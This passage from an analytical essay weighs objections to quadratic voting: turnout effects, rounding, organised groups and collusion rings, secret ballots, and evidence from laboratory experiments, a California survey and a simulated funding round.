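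The table applies this and other assumptions to a minority of 10 percent, opposed by the other 90 percent. Everyone on the same side cares equally. The minority deserves to win if each member cares more than nine times as much as each opponent. The last column compares the two sides' total stakes at the point where the minority starts to win.

| Rule and behaviour | Votes per head rise with | Minority wins if it cares more than | Its total stake at that point |
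|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote, everyone votes | Nothing | Never wins | None is enough |
| QV, spending in dollars proportional to intensity | Square root of intensity | 81 times as much | 9 times the majority's |
| QV, everyone votes and buys ideally | Intensity | 9 times as much | Equal to the majority's |
| One person, one vote, only cost matters | Intensity | 9 times as much | Equal to the majority's |
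| QV, satisfaction from voting grows with intensity | Square of intensity | 3 times as much | A third of the majority's |
| QV, only cost matters | Cube of intensity | 2.08 times as much | 23% of the majority's |

The critics are right that QV gives intense minorities too much influence if people who care more are more likely to turn out. In the cost-only model, a minority that cares three times as much as its opponents would win even though its total stake is a third of theirs. If people spend dollars in proportion to how much they care, QV gives the same minority too little influence, and it would lose even if it cared fifty times as much as its opponents.

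The cube also depends on people paying with money. Suppose each person instead receives voice credits for one ballot and can't save them. If the ballot has a single question, everyone who turns out spends all their credits and casts the same number of votes. A voter's gain from turning out is then proportional to her stake, and the right side wins, as it does under one person, one vote when turnout is costly.

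With several questions on the ballot, this model even removes the advantage of rare voters. Suppose a rare voter has a stake in one of sixteen questions and a regular voter has the same stake in all of them. On the rare voter's question, she casts four votes and the regular voter casts one. But the regular voter casts sixteen votes in total, all on questions she has a stake in, so she gains four times as much from going to the polls and is four times as likely to go. Averaged over everyone of each type, including those who stay home, the two types therefore cast equal numbers of votes on that question, which matches their equal stakes. The result holds for any mix of stakes, provided each vote has the same chance of mattering, because the credit formula divides a voter's stakes by their norm, and her probability of turning out is proportional to that same norm.

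### Why people vote anyway

Kaplow and Kominers find the cubic result interesting but doubt it matters in practice, because the cost-only model predicts that almost nobody votes in a large electorate. Yet more than 100 million Americans vote in presidential elections, and the chance of deciding the result can't be their reason. Kaplow and Kominers cite estimates that a vote had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, and that the chance is about 1 in 89,000 in House elections and 1 in 15,000 in state legislative races. Even in a state race, someone with $10,000 at stake would gain only 67 cents by voting. If a vote had the same chance of mattering under QV, she would gain 11 cents.

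Turnout also doesn't follow the chance that one vote decides the election. In the 2008 US presidential election, that chance was around 1 in 10 million in a handful of states and less than 1 in a billion in others, but turnout differed between states by far less than a factor of 100.

Most voters must therefore get some satisfaction from voting, and even a little is enough to invalidate the cost-only model. If 50,000 people in a city vote out of duty, the few hundred who would have voted only to change the result stay at home because their votes hardly matter. Turnout then depends only on cost and satisfaction. The cubic result is more plausible where few people vote and duty matters little, such as in an optional online poll about parking.

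People may get more satisfaction from voting when they have strong views. Kaplow and Kominers note that one person, one vote would then roughly reflect intensity, while QV would roughly reflect its square. This case corresponds to the table row in which the minority needs to care only three times as much.

But that figure requires low turnout. If half the majority votes, the minority can turn out at no more than twice that rate, and even then it needs to care 4.5 times as much to win. If 90 percent of the majority votes, a minority with full turnout needs to care 8.1 times as much, close to the correct figure of nine. Compulsory voting would remove the double counting. Without it, some double counting seems likely. *Voter Turnout and Preference Aggregation*, a study of the 2004 American presidential election, finds that voluntary voting gives disproportionate weight to people with strong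 preferences and to people for whom voting is easy.

### Who stays at home

Low turnout does no harm if it has nothing to do with people's opinions. Suppose 600 residents want a new library, 400 oppose it, and all have equal stakes. If a tenth of each side votes, the library wins 60 to 40, which is the right result. If 55 percent of supporters and 90 percent of opponents vote, it loses 330 to 360, although overall turnout has risen from 10 to 69 percent.

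Kaplow and Kominers (2020), in *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout*, model an electorate so large that no single vote matters. They prove that if people's opinions are independent of the cost of voting and the satisfaction they get from it, those who vote have the same spread of opinions as everyone else, however few they are. If opinions can be related to cost and satisfaction in any way, voters can have any spread of opinions, and any result is possible. Random differences in cost and satisfaction make voters more representative and push turnout towards 50 percent, so turnout that starts above 50 percent can fall as voters become more representative.

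QV is as exposed to uneven turnout as one person, one vote, because it finds the welfare-maximising outcome only for the people who vote. Suppose each member of a 10 percent minority cares 20 times as much as each opponent. The minority ought to win, and if everyone who turns out buys votes in proportion to their stake, it will win as long as its turnout rate is more than 45 percent of the majority's. Below that, QV gives the minority too little influence. Under one person, one vote, the same minority could win only if its turnout rate were more than nine times the majority's.

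Unrepresentative turnout is common under the present system. *Voter Turnout and Preference Aggregation* finds that young, poor, less educated and minority voters were under-represented in 2004, and that all of these groups except the less educated tended to prefer Democrats. Kaplow and Kominers can only speculate about whether QV would make this worse. It might make voting more burdensome by causing "QV headaches", their term for the effort and anxiety of working out how many votes to buy. Thoughtful people might have more of these headaches than careless ones, and people who dislike arithmetic might give up.

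QV might also make voting less satisfying. Paying for votes, even a trivial sum, could make voting feel less like a civic duty, and some people may resent that others can buy more votes. Some evidence suggests that satisfaction depends on how people vote. Kaplow and Kominers cite research on Swiss postal ballots, which made voting easier but may also have made it less rewarding. If QV deterred people of all opinions equally, the result would stay the same, but nobody knows which opinions it would deter most.

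QV also depends on voters' sense of duty, which it might weaken. Without that sense of duty, almost nobody would vote in a large election, and people with the most intense preferences would be far overrepresented among those who did. But the theory also requires dutiful voters to consider only their own stakes when they vote. If they instead vote for what they think is best for everyone, the total will reflect their guesses about other people's interests.

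### Rounding a fraction of a cent

A voter with $10,000 at stake and a one in a million chance of changing the result should buy 0.005 votes, which cost 25 millionths of a dollar. Kaplow and Kominers expect almost everyone who takes the trouble to go to the polls to round such amounts to something familiar, such as one vote for $1. That voter would then buy 200 times as many votes as they should and spend 40,000 times as much.

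If people rounded up or down at random in the right proportions, the errors would cancel out. In an electorate of a million people like Jill, 5,000 would have to buy one vote each and the other 995,000 none. If a tenth of them rounded up instead, they would cast 20 times as many votes as they should.

A fairly small group of people who round up could also cast far more votes than the ideal voters. Suppose 250,000 people cast one vote each, and the other 750,000 calculate correctly and see that a vote is now very unlikely to matter. By Kaplow and Kominers's rough estimate, calculators with $10,000 at stake buy 0.04 votes each and those with $100,000 buy 0.4. Even if a tenth of the calculators have the larger stake, all 750,000 together cast fewer than 60,000 votes, compared with 250,000 from the people who round up.

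If everyone buys one vote, QV gives the same result as one person, one vote, and an intense minority gains no extra influence. The minority could do even worse if people with strong feelings think harder about how much to spend and so buy fractions of a vote, while lukewarm voters buy whole ones.

Kaplow and Kominers think it more likely that people who care more would spend somewhat more. Some might buy two votes for $4, and others might spend $10, which buys about 3.2 votes. The result would then lie somewhere between one person, one vote and ideal QV. It would also depend on whether people scale their dollars or their votes to how much they care. Someone who cares ten times as much as her neighbour might spend $100 where he spends $10, but she would get only 3.2 times his votes. That is why the minority in the table needs to care 81 times as much when people match dollars to intensity.

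Voice credits avoid much of this trouble when a ballot has several questions. If the chance that a vote will matter is about the same on every question, it doesn't affect the best way to divide the credits, and a voter with 16 credits rarely needs to cast hundredths of a vote.

### Groups that set the going rate

When people have no idea how many votes to buy, they may follow a group they identify with. Kaplow and Kominers imagine religious leaders telling their congregations to spend at least as much on votes for the candidate who shares their values as they put on the collection plate each week, perhaps $10. Churchgoers who already give more than $1,500 a year would hardly notice the cost. A celebrity, an editor or a campaign could suggest a figure in the same way.

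Such a group would overwhelm ideal voters. A follower who spends $10 casts as many votes as 632 people who buy 0.005 votes each. If the ideal voters expected this, they might buy even fewer votes, because their votes would matter even less. A few percent of the electorate could then decide the election, regardless of what was at stake for everyone else.

The group is less powerful against people who spend $1 each. If 3 percent of voters belong to a group whose members each spend $10, they cast 9.5 votes for every 100 people in the electorate instead of three. A side with 47 percent support that includes this group beats a side with 53 percent, but a side with 46 percent loses. Kaplow and Kominers expect such groups to matter only in close contests.

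The effect is larger when a whole side follows the same advice. If one side's voters spend $2 each and the other's spend $1 each, the first side wins with anything over 41.4 percent of the voters. If they spend $10 each, they win with a little more than 24 percent. The quadratic price limits small groups, since a minority of 10 percent would have to spend more than $81 each to beat opponents who spend $1. But a quarter of the electorate could do it with $10 each, and most people who care at all can afford that.

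Organisers can gain less under one person, one vote, where a group that starts at 50 percent turnout can at best double its votes. Under QV they can also double turnout, then more than triple the group's votes again by persuading everyone to spend $10 instead of $1. That advantage is partly legitimate, because people who care more are more likely to follow the advice, but it also reflects how well organised a group is. If two groups have the same size and stakes, but only one has a weekly meeting where someone suggests an amount, that group could cast 3.2 votes for every vote the other casts.

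Opponents can respond with a suggestion of their own. Kaplow and Kominers imagine rival slogans such as "Five (dollars) for Fran" and "Ten for Teresa", with the amounts climbing from one election to the next until everybody tires of it and the amounts fall again. If both sides settle on the same amount, the larger side wins, as it would under one person, one vote. They think this contest between suggested amounts might be the most important change QV would bring. They acknowledge that all of this is conjecture, since nobody had yet run a large election under QV.

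### Rings that buy votes together

A group can also agree in advance how many votes its members will buy. Suppose ten friends have the same stake, and each would buy one vote on her own because a vote is worth $2 to her. If she also counts what her votes are worth to the other nine, each vote is worth $20 to the group, and she buys ten. The group then casts 100 votes instead of ten. Weyl shows that in any group of M people who have equal stakes and act together, each member buys M times as many votes as she would alone.

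The economist Robin Hanson, who blogs at Overcoming Bias, raised this problem in *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*. He argued that under ordinary voting, acting as a bloc stops helping once all its members are sure to vote and know which side they want, whereas under QV larger blocs keep gaining because they have a reason to buy more votes. He later added that blocs also gain under both rules by trading votes among their members, so the advantage never quite stops growing under ordinary voting either. In a later review of *Radical Markets*, he still listed collusion as an obvious potential problem.

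A commenter on Hanson's post argued the reverse. The commenter reasoned that if the cost of v votes is v raised to some power, a higher power gives people more reason to collude, and one person, one vote amounts to an infinitely high power. The commenter is right about recruiting people. Someone with $400 to spend on an election can buy 20 votes under QV, or 40 if she gives $100 to each of three friends and keeps $100. Recruiting three friends doubles her votes under QV, quadruples them under one person, one vote, and makes no difference under linear pricing. Hanson is right about a group whose members are already on the same side and would all vote anyway. They gain nothing from an agreement under one person, one vote, but a great deal under QV.

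### What stops a ring

A promise to buy extra votes is tempting to break. Each of the ten friends pays $100 for ten votes, which are worth only $20 to her personally. If she secretly buys one vote instead, she saves $99 and gives up $18 in expected gains. Weyl concludes that in evenly balanced contests, this temptation will probably keep rings from doing much harm, especially if the law rewards members who report them.

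The temptation is weaker when one side is well ahead. In the bridge example, a lone opponent has to spend $10,000 to overturn the supporters' lead of about 100 votes, but a hundred opponents can do it for $1 each. An opponent who knows that the other 99 have paid also knows that her vote decides the outcome, so she has every reason to pay too. Weyl calculates that even in an electorate the size of California's, a secret ring of three to seven people could be enough if nobody expected it.

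He therefore relies mainly on the public's reaction. If people think a ring may exist, they expect a closer contest and buy more votes, and the ring has to beat those too. The rough argument that put the chance of a lone extremist at L/(Nm), where L is her loss, N the number of voters and m the average gain, can be extended to a ring. If M people with that loss act together, each buys M times as many votes, and there are M of them. The ring can then succeed with a probability of up to

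M²L/(Nm).

If the public thinks a ring is more likely than this limit, supporters buy enough votes to defeat it. In the town, where L is $10,000 and Nm is $500,000, the limit reaches 100 percent when the ring has about seven members. Seven households in the path of the bridge, with $70,000 at stake between them, could therefore block the bridge even if everyone knew about them. In a city of a million with the same stakes, seven households could succeed at most 1 percent of the time, and 71 would be needed to be sure of success. The number needed grows with the square root of the population, so a ring the public expects is a danger mainly to small electorates.

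For Proposition 8, Weyl assumes that the largest stakes are distributed like the highest incomes. If the 100 strongest opponents of same-sex marriage formed a ring and the public knew how likely this was, expected inefficiency would rise from 0.058 percent to about 0.5 percent. A ring would need roughly a thousand members to do serious harm. He thinks the authorities would notice a ring of that size, since its members would be rich and outspoken. Georgescu and colleagues say his findings show that QV is somewhat robust to collusion, which is a fair summary if the public knows how likely a ring is.

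That condition is the weak point. Kaplow and Kominers note that opinion polls are too small to pick up a few extremists or members of a ring, who would also have good reason to lie to pollsters. The number of people required in practice therefore lies somewhere between the 1,000 in Weyl's calculation for a prepared public and the handful for an unprepared one.

### Congregations are not conspiracies

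Kaplow and Kominers also think Weyl's analysis misses the groups that matter most, such as churches and campaigns, which behave differently from secret rings. One can easily imagine thousands or even millions of members each spending $10, and they have little reason to cheat. Someone who already gives money and time to a congregation is unlikely to defy its leader to save $10, and may feel guilty if she does. As an electorate grows, these groups grow in number and size, so a larger population doesn't dilute them as it dilutes a ring of fixed size.

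Their last argument concerns the public's reaction. Weyl expects people to buy more votes when they suspect a ring, because a tie becomes more likely. Kaplow and Kominers expect careful voters to buy fewer, because the group has added so many votes that a tie becomes less likely. Which reaction occurs depends on the size of the group. A ring that just cancels out a small lead makes the contest close and gives its opponents reason to buy more votes, while a group that casts far more votes than everyone else makes the result look settled, so its opponents give up.

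The habit of buying one vote, which Weyl thinks would protect QV from extremists, offers much less protection from large groups. If 6,000 residents support the bridge, 4,000 oppose it, and each buys one vote, a lone extremist would have to spend about $4 million to defeat it. A group of 100 opponents could defeat it by buying 21 votes each, at $441 per person, and all 4,000 opponents could do so by buying 1.5 votes each, at $2.25 per person. Because the cost rises with the square of the votes bought, a large group can buy a result for far less than one person can. Kaplow and Kominers therefore have the stronger case wherever large organised groups already exist.

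The case is weaker as an objection to QV in particular. Large groups win by getting people who mostly care about the issue to spend more, and their opponents can organise too. Under one person, one vote, the 4,000 would lose even if each of them cared ten times as much as each supporter. A critic needs to show that groups with strong organisations and low stakes are common enough to outweigh cases like this one.

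### False identities and secret ballots

One person who poses as several gets some of the benefits of a ring without trusting anyone. Weyl estimates that in California a single very intense voter would need between one and two dozen false identities to do real damage if nobody expected the fraud, and hundreds of thousands if people did. Fraud takes more identities than a ring takes members because false identities add nothing to the stakes. In the bridge example, someone with $10,000 to lose would need to pose as 50 people to match the seven households, and as 5,000 people in the city of a million.

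A rich voter could also pay real people to vote for her side. Park and Rivest, in *Towards Secure Quadratic Voting*, say that Weyl's analysis doesn't eliminate this problem, and they recommend addressing collusion before using QV where the stakes are high. The usual defence is a secret ballot, which stops people from proving to a buyer how they voted.

QV needs more secrecy than ordinary voting does. Suppose v votes cost v² cents, and the authorities publish a list of payments without names. A buyer could give two supporters exactly $42.13 each to spend on votes, then check the list for two payments of that amount. He would get about 130 votes for $84.26, half what they would cost if he bought them all himself. Park and Rivest therefore want the authorities to reveal only the totals. They illustrate this with wax votes. A voter who pays v² receives a block weighing v grams and drops it into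 her candidate's container. Officials melt the contents before weighing them, so nobody can tell how large each block was.

Two friends who agree to split their credits between each other's causes could both cheat in a secret ballot, but *Quadratic voting and collusion*, a post on LessWrong, argues that many people keep such promises even when nobody can check. The problem is still limited to people who trust one another, and few people trust a large number of strangers.

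Some commenters questioned whether this was a problem. One compared it to the Teamsters, an American trade union, joining forces with the civil rights movement in the 1960s, and asked how anyone could tell bad collusion from good solidarity. The post's author answered that QV exists to measure how much people care, and that letting them spread their votes across other people's ballots spoils the measurement.

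The author is right about the measurement, but the harm depends on who can swap credits. If everyone could swap equally well, the extra votes would be spread across all causes. The distortion arises when some single-issue voters trust one another enough to swap, while people with equally strong feelings have no one they trust to swap with and so gain no extra votes.

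## Evidence from experiments and simulations

Kaplow and Kominers guessed that people might make their spending, rather than their votes, proportional to how much they care. If so, quadratic voting (QV) would give intense minorities too little influence. Experimenters can test this guess by setting each person's stake and counting the votes she buys.

### Buying votes in the laboratory

Goeree and Zhang (2016), in *One Man, One Bid*, recruited 250 students in Zurich and put them in groups of three or eleven. In each round, a computer gave every student a preferred option, A or B with equal probability, and a stake of either 10 points, with a probability of three quarters, or 70 points. A student gained her stake if her option won and lost it otherwise. Under QV she could buy up to ten whole votes and got back the average of what the others had paid. The students used both majority rule and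 QV for 20 rounds. Each group then chose one of the two for 20 more rounds.

The table shows how much of the achievable welfare each rule captured in the final rounds. A coin toss would score 0 on average, and a rule that always chose the right side would score 100.

| Group size | Price of v votes | Majority rule | QV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2v²/3 | 78.6 | 93.0 |
| 11 | 2v²/3 | 71.2 | 89.1 |
| 11 | v²/3 | 71.0 | 84.8 |

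The figures for majority rule are predictions for the same sets of stakes. They are reliable because fewer than 1 percent of votes under majority rule went against the voter's own preference. Expected inefficiency is half the difference between a score and 100, so in the last row it was 14.5 percent for majority rule and 7.6 percent for QV.

QV fell short of 100 partly because the students with the larger stake bought too few votes compared with the others. They had seven times as much to gain, but in groups of three they bought only 2.7 times as many votes on average (4.39 against 1.61). That is close to the square root of seven, 2.65, so votes rose roughly with the square root of stakes. At the higher price, both kinds of student spent about the same fraction of their stakes, as Kaplow and Kominers had guessed. At the lower price, the students with small stakes spent a larger fraction,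 which weakened the intense voters further.

Students also bought about as many votes in groups of eleven as in groups of three when the price was the same, although a vote is roughly half as likely to matter in the larger group. They seem to have considered the price of votes but hardly at all the chance that their votes would decide the outcome. The underdog effect depends on voters buying more when they expect a tie, so it may be weaker in practice than Weyl's equation implies. But the students knew only that each person was equally likely to favour either option, so neither side was the underdog.

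The most informative rounds pitted a few students with large stakes against a majority with small ones, where the minority had more to gain in total. Majority rule scores −100 in these rounds by definition. QV scored 55 at the higher price and 43 at the lower one, equivalent to choosing the right side between 70 and 80 percent of the time. When the majority had more to gain in total, QV scored above 90. A rough calculation from the last row of the table suggests that a little over half the welfare QV lost came from minorities that should have won but didn't, and the rest from minorities that won when they shouldn't have.

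In every version of the experiment, the students with small stakes also earned more under QV than they would have under majority rule. Those with large stakes earned more only in groups of three. In groups of eleven, they did equally well at the lower price and worse at the higher one, because they paid for votes and the refund passed much of their money to the others. Eighteen of the twenty groups of eleven chose QV for the final rounds, but only four of the ten groups of three did. Some students complained that others could buy no votes and still collect the refund.

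Goeree and Zhang's results count against the claim that intense voters would exploit everyone else under the money form of QV. They provide less evidence about an intense minority that everyone expects in advance, because the computer assigned large stakes to both sides equally often. Goeree and Zhang planned further experiments in which the smaller side would care more.

### A minority with inside information

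In *A Study of Quadratic Voting*, Liang (2021) looked for a case in which QV should benefit an intense minority and harm everyone else. A society votes on whether to audit its officials, and only the officials know whether they have a chance to steal. If they do, taxpayers stand to lose more than the officials gain. The officials then buy many votes against the audit, while the taxpayers, unsure whether they need it, buy few.

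In one of Liang's examples, voters under QV usually reject an audit when there is something to steal and approve it when there isn't, which is worse than never auditing. Majority rule can do better because taxpayers greatly outnumber officials. Lalley and Weyl's theorem assumes that a voter's stake reveals nothing about anyone else's, but here an official with a lot to lose knows that the taxpayers have a lot to gain.

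Liang then tested a small version online, with one official and two taxpayers in each group. Theory predicted that majority rule would beat QV, but the two did about equally well. Some officials bought few votes against an audit that would cost them money, and a few voted for it. Liang suggests that they hoped the others would return the favour, since each group stayed together for many rounds and saw the vote totals after each one.

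An official who faces thousands of strangers in a single election has no such reason to be kind, so the experiment is weak evidence against the theoretical danger. When Liang let the groups choose a voting rule, six of the nine chose majority rule.

### Four California propositions

Casella and Sanchez (2022), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested a credit-based form of QV on real political questions. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and assigned about half to QV and the rest to storable votes. After removing those who didn't finish or failed an attention check, they had 313 people in the QV sample and 306 in the storable-votes sample.

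The respondents considered four propositions that campaigners were preparing for the November ballot:

- allowing bilingual classes in public schools again
- making state police check the immigration status of people they stop for an offence, and report those without papers
- raising the experience teachers need for tenure from two years to five
- requiring a public vote on infrastructure projects above $2 billion

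Each respondent first said whether she was for or against each proposition, or abstained. She then divided 100 points among the four propositions according to how important they were to her. Finally, those in the QV sample chose one of four kinds of ballot. For each proposition that passed, Casella and Sanchez promised to give $250 to an organisation that supported it, so the votes had some real effect.

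| Ballot | Weight of each vote | Total weight | Chose it | Should have chosen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One red vote | 2 | 2 | 40% | 24% |
| Two yellow votes | 1.5 | 3 | 35% | 35% |
| Three green votes | 1.2 | 3.6 | 16% | 28% |
| Four blue votes | 1 | 4 | 9% | 13% |

Under the credit formula, a person's ideal votes are proportional to her stakes. The last column shows the ballot closest to that ideal, with the points as the measure of stakes. By this standard, at least 16 percent of respondents put all their votes on one question when they should have spread them.

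Casella and Sanchez also estimated that respondents tended to choose the red vote once their top question had a third more points than the next. Under the formula, it would have needed about 2.35 times as many. A voter who gives the propositions 40, 28, 16 and 16 points should cast four blue votes under the formula, but one red vote under the typical respondent's rule. The red vote would double her influence on the question that holds 40 of her points and give up any say over the questions that hold the other 60. These rules describe only a tendency, since about half of the choices didn't fit them.

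As a result, fewer people decided each question. On infrastructure projects, 264 respondents took a side in the ordinary vote, but only about 120 spent a QV vote on it. On immigration, the number fell from 266 to about 178. The ballot caused part of the drop, because people had to either drop a question or give it the same weight as their other choices. Full QV would let them spend a small fraction of their credits on a question they cared about only a little.

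QV and majority rule gave the same result on all four propositions. The immigration measure came closest to a reversal, with 130 people for and 136 against under majority rule, and 124.4 votes for and 124.6 against under QV. Its supporters had 4,137 points and its opponents 4,269, so rejecting it was narrowly the right result.

### Ten thousand resampled elections

One election is a single data point, so Casella and Sanchez used a technique called bootstrapping to see how results would vary. They drew 313 people at random from the sample, putting each person back before the next draw, so that some appeared several times and others not at all. They then held the election again with these people's opinions, points and votes. They did this 10,000 times under each of four assumptions about behaviour:

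- Rule A: people vote as they did in the survey.
- Rule B: people follow the tendencies that Casella and Sanchez estimated from the survey, including the randomness.
- Rule C: people choose the ballot closest to the ideal.
- Rule D: people follow rule C half the time and choose at random otherwise.

Averaged over the four rules, a minority won at least one proposition in 30 percent of the simulations. QV captured 98 percent of the achievable welfare, compared with 95 percent for majority rule. The laboratory scores use the same scale, so these figures correspond to expected inefficiencies of 1 percent and 2.5 percent.

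In 31 percent of the simulations where the minority won under quadratic voting, welfare was lower than under majority rule. These cases made up about 9 percent of all the simulated elections. The share of minority victories that lowered welfare was 36 percent when people voted as they did in the survey and 14 percent when they chose the best ballot, so much of the harm came from how people used their votes.

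The harm was common partly because majority rule made few wrong decisions in this sample, so QV had little to correct and could do damage by reversing right ones. In the storable-votes sample, majority rule rejected the immigration measure by 129 people to 125, although supporters had 4,340 points and opponents 3,468. That one mistake reduced the welfare captured by majority rule to 60 percent. In the QV sample, the same kind of mistake would have left it at 95 percent.

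The two samples differed only by chance, and Casella and Sanchez tried two ways to correct for the difference. In their 2019 working paper, they reweighted the draws so that opinions on immigration matched those of the two samples combined. In the journal version, they combined the samples instead. They could no longer use rule A, because half of the respondents had never seen a QV ballot.

| Data | Simulations with a minority victory | Welfare captured, QV | Welfare captured, majority rule | Minority victories that lost welfare |
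|---|---|---|---|---|
| QV sample alone | 30% | 98% | 95% | 31% |
| Reweighted (2019) | 38% | 98% | 91% | 17% |
| Both samples joined (2022) | 34% | 97% | 89% | 13% |

The last column counts simulations with at least one minority victory. In the combined data, QV did harm in only about 4 percent of all simulations, and under rule C, 3 percent of those with a minority victory lost welfare. QV's performance hardly changed from row to row, but majority rule's got worse, so minority victories were more often justified.

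None of these differences in average welfare is statistically significant. The ten thousand simulations all reuse the same few hundred people, and the difference between the two rules is small compared with how much each varies from one draw to the next. Still, QV captured more welfare on average than majority rule under every rule of behaviour, in both versions of the analysis. When Casella and Sanchez made people choose their ballots and questions completely at random, QV did as well on average as majority rule, so careless voting removed QV's advantage in these data without making it worse.

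QV also spread victories more evenly than majority rule. Casella and Sanchez added up the points each person placed on propositions that went her way and measured how unequal these totals were. Among simulations with a minority victory, inequality was lower under QV than under majority rule in 67 percent with the QV sample and 85 percent with the joined data.

The greatest weakness of this evidence is that it includes no small minorities. Casella and Sanchez chose the propositions from a list of ten after a pilot survey, partly because they seemed unlikely to produce a landslide. In the two samples together, the smallest minority was 42 percent of those who took a side. Supporters of the immigration measure were the only minority that cared noticeably more than their opponents, with an average of 33 points against 29. On bilingual classes and infrastructure projects, people in the majority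 cared more. The simulations therefore show how QV affects close contests between sides that care about equally. They provide almost no evidence about a group of 5 or 10 percent with very strong feelings, the kind that worries critics and that QV's designers want to protect.

The samples were also small and came from people who do paid tasks online. No one campaigned, and respondents had no reason to report their points honestly, since Casella and Sanchez found no simple reward that would encourage honesty.

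### Ordinary votes and storable votes

Casella and Sanchez also simulated QV with an added ordinary vote for everyone on each proposition. In the QV sample, this reduced the share of simulations with a minority victory from 30 to 19 percent, and the share of minority victories that lost welfare from 31 to 18 percent. Average welfare stayed almost the same. In the joined data, where more of the minority victories were justified, the ordinary votes reduced the welfare captured from 97 to 95 percent, and the share of minority victories that lost welfare fell only from 13 to 11 percent.

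Ordinary votes helped most when people voted as they had in the survey. Under rule A, the share of minority victories that reduced welfare fell from 36 to 17 percent, because the ordinary votes diluted the red votes that people had used too freely. But respondents had chosen their ballots without knowing about any ordinary votes, and might have concentrated their votes even more if they had.

The other sample used a version of storable votes in which everyone had one ordinary vote on each proposition and a single bonus vote to add to any of them. With the joined data, 18 percent of simulations had a minority victory, about half the share under QV. Storable votes captured 94 percent of the welfare, compared with 97 percent for QV and 89 percent for majority rule. The share of minority victories that lost welfare was about the same as under QV. Most of the extra minority victories under QV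 brought small welfare gains, so a town that wanted fewer minority victories could choose storable votes and lose little welfare.

An earlier laboratory test of storable votes by Casella et al. (2006) found that welfare followed the theoretical predictions almost perfectly. In the California survey, by contrast, about a quarter of respondents didn't put the bonus vote on the question they had given the most points, and on immigration their choices changed the result. Sixteen supporters and seven opponents who cared most about immigration used their bonus vote elsewhere, while fourteen opponents and six supporters put theirs on immigration although they cared more about something else. The measure failed by 181 votes to 170. If all these people had followed their points, it would have passed by about 180 to 174, which was the better result in that sample. The lopsided mistakes may have been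 chance, but they show that a few dozen people can decide a close vote by how they use their extra votes.

### A simulated funding round

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, simulated a different use of QV. Optimism, a blockchain network, has a panel of voters divide money among software projects as a reward for past work. Its first round used a form of QV in which each voter had the same number of tokens to spread over the projects, and a project's share of the fund depended on the sum of the square roots of the tokens each voter gave it. There is no winning side in this system, so a small group of enthusiasts can only enlarge a project's share.

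Yu and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects, drawing each voter's preferences at random so that she liked a few projects much more than the rest. They then had some voters collude. When two voters split their tokens between two favoured projects, projects' shares of the fund changed by about 1 percent of their usual size. In the same kind of test, the shares changed by 6 or 7 percent when the fund followed the average of the voters' allocations, so quadratic voting resisted collusion by small groups better.

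Yu and colleagues report a far larger gap for schemes organised by the projects themselves. On their scale of distortion, QV scored about 0.25, and rules based on the average or the median scored more than 9,000. This gap seems to reflect the size of the simulated conspiracies more than the voting rules. A score of about 9,200 results when four projects split the entire fund between them, which could happen only if practically every voter joined the scheme. In the formula for QV, by contrast, voters outside the scheme keep their ordinary preferences.

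Neither test directly addresses rare voters. In the simulation, every voter takes part with the same number of tokens, and there is only one round, so nobody can save tokens.

### Evidence on people who vote rarely

None of these experiments and simulations directly measures the influence of rare voters. The students in Zurich took part in every round, the Californians answered questions about all four propositions in one sitting, and the simulated voters all voted. Georgescu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet rigorously studied the form of QV that gives voters equal credits, and that QV had seen little use in practice.

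One of those uses was in Colorado, where Democrats in the state House of Representatives voted in 2019 on which bills to fund. Liang writes that the legislators thought QV gave them a better signal than the previous year's method, but their approval doesn't show whether members with one favourite bill got more than members who spread their credits. Researchers have also used QV in opinion surveys. According to Casella and Sanchez, David Quarfoot and colleagues ran a large one for a 2017 study, with special software and a training video. Such a survey can show how people divide credits, but not who would have stayed away from a real vote.

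The closest substitute is the 40 percent of Casella and Sanchez's QV sample who chose the red vote, which let them vote on only one of four questions. On immigration, they were about a quarter of those who cast a QV vote and had 36 percent of the votes. On bilingual classes, where fewer people used a red vote, they were 12 percent of voters and had 18 percent of the votes. Concentrating their votes gave them roughly one and a half times the influence proportional to their numbers on the question they chose. Across all four questions, they had less than 30 percent of the votes, though they were 40 percent of the sample.

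These respondents were not rare voters in the critics' sense, since most of them probably had opinions on the other questions too. The survey's measure of welfare also can't detect the problem critics describe, because everyone had the same 100 points. A person who cared mildly about one question and not at all about the rest would have put all 100 points on that question, so the measure would count her as an intense voter with too little influence.

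In the QV sample, 15 people abstained on bilingual classes, 25 on teachers' tenure, 47 on immigration and 49 on infrastructure projects. People who abstained on several questions had fewer places to spend their votes, much like the rare voters in the theory, and may have used the red vote more often. The published tables don't compare abstention with use of the red vote, but Casella and Sanchez have made their data public, so someone could check. Testing the charge itself would require records of the same people over many votes, showing which votes they skipped and how they spent their credits, and a measure of stakes that doesn't give everyone the same total.

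## Averaging over many scenarios

The fifth premise of the charge is that rare voters and intense minorities get too much influence on average, across the situations in which people might use QV. A single example can't establish or refute this. The bridge that one extremist defeats counts against QV, and the park that majority rule rejects counts for it, but neither example shows how often such votes occur.

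Averaging requires choosing a range of scenarios, a weight for each, and a quantity to average, such as the share of bills a minority wins or the share of achievable welfare lost. Someone who lists ten examples and counts how many go badly is implicitly giving each one a weight of a tenth.

Such choices can change the answer even when people agree on what is fair. In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) ask how many votes delegates from groups of different sizes should have to give every citizen equal influence. If citizens' preferences are independent and follow the same distribution everywhere, votes should be proportional to the square root of a group's size, so a group four times as large gets twice the votes. If the groups themselves tend to disagree, the fair ratio soon becomes four to one.

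### How large the minorities are

In the model of a bloc that saves its credits for a few bills, a minority with a share x of the seats can win up to (x/(1 − x))² of the bills from a majority that never adapts, and half as many from one that plays well. If every x from 0 to 50 percent is equally likely, the average against a majority that never adapts is

2 × ∫ (x/(1 − x))² dx = 3 − 4 ln 2 ≈ 0.227,

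with the integral running from 0 to 0.5. Minorities then win 22.7 percent of bills with an average of 25 percent of the seats. The table repeats the calculation for other ranges.

| Minority sizes, all equally likely | Average share of seats | Bills won, QV, majority never adapts | Bills won, QV, majority plays well | Bills won, linear pricing, majority never adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 10% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 11.6% |
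| 0–50% | 25% | 22.7% | 11.4% | 38.6% |
| 20–50% | 35% | 36.7% | 18.3% | 56.7% |
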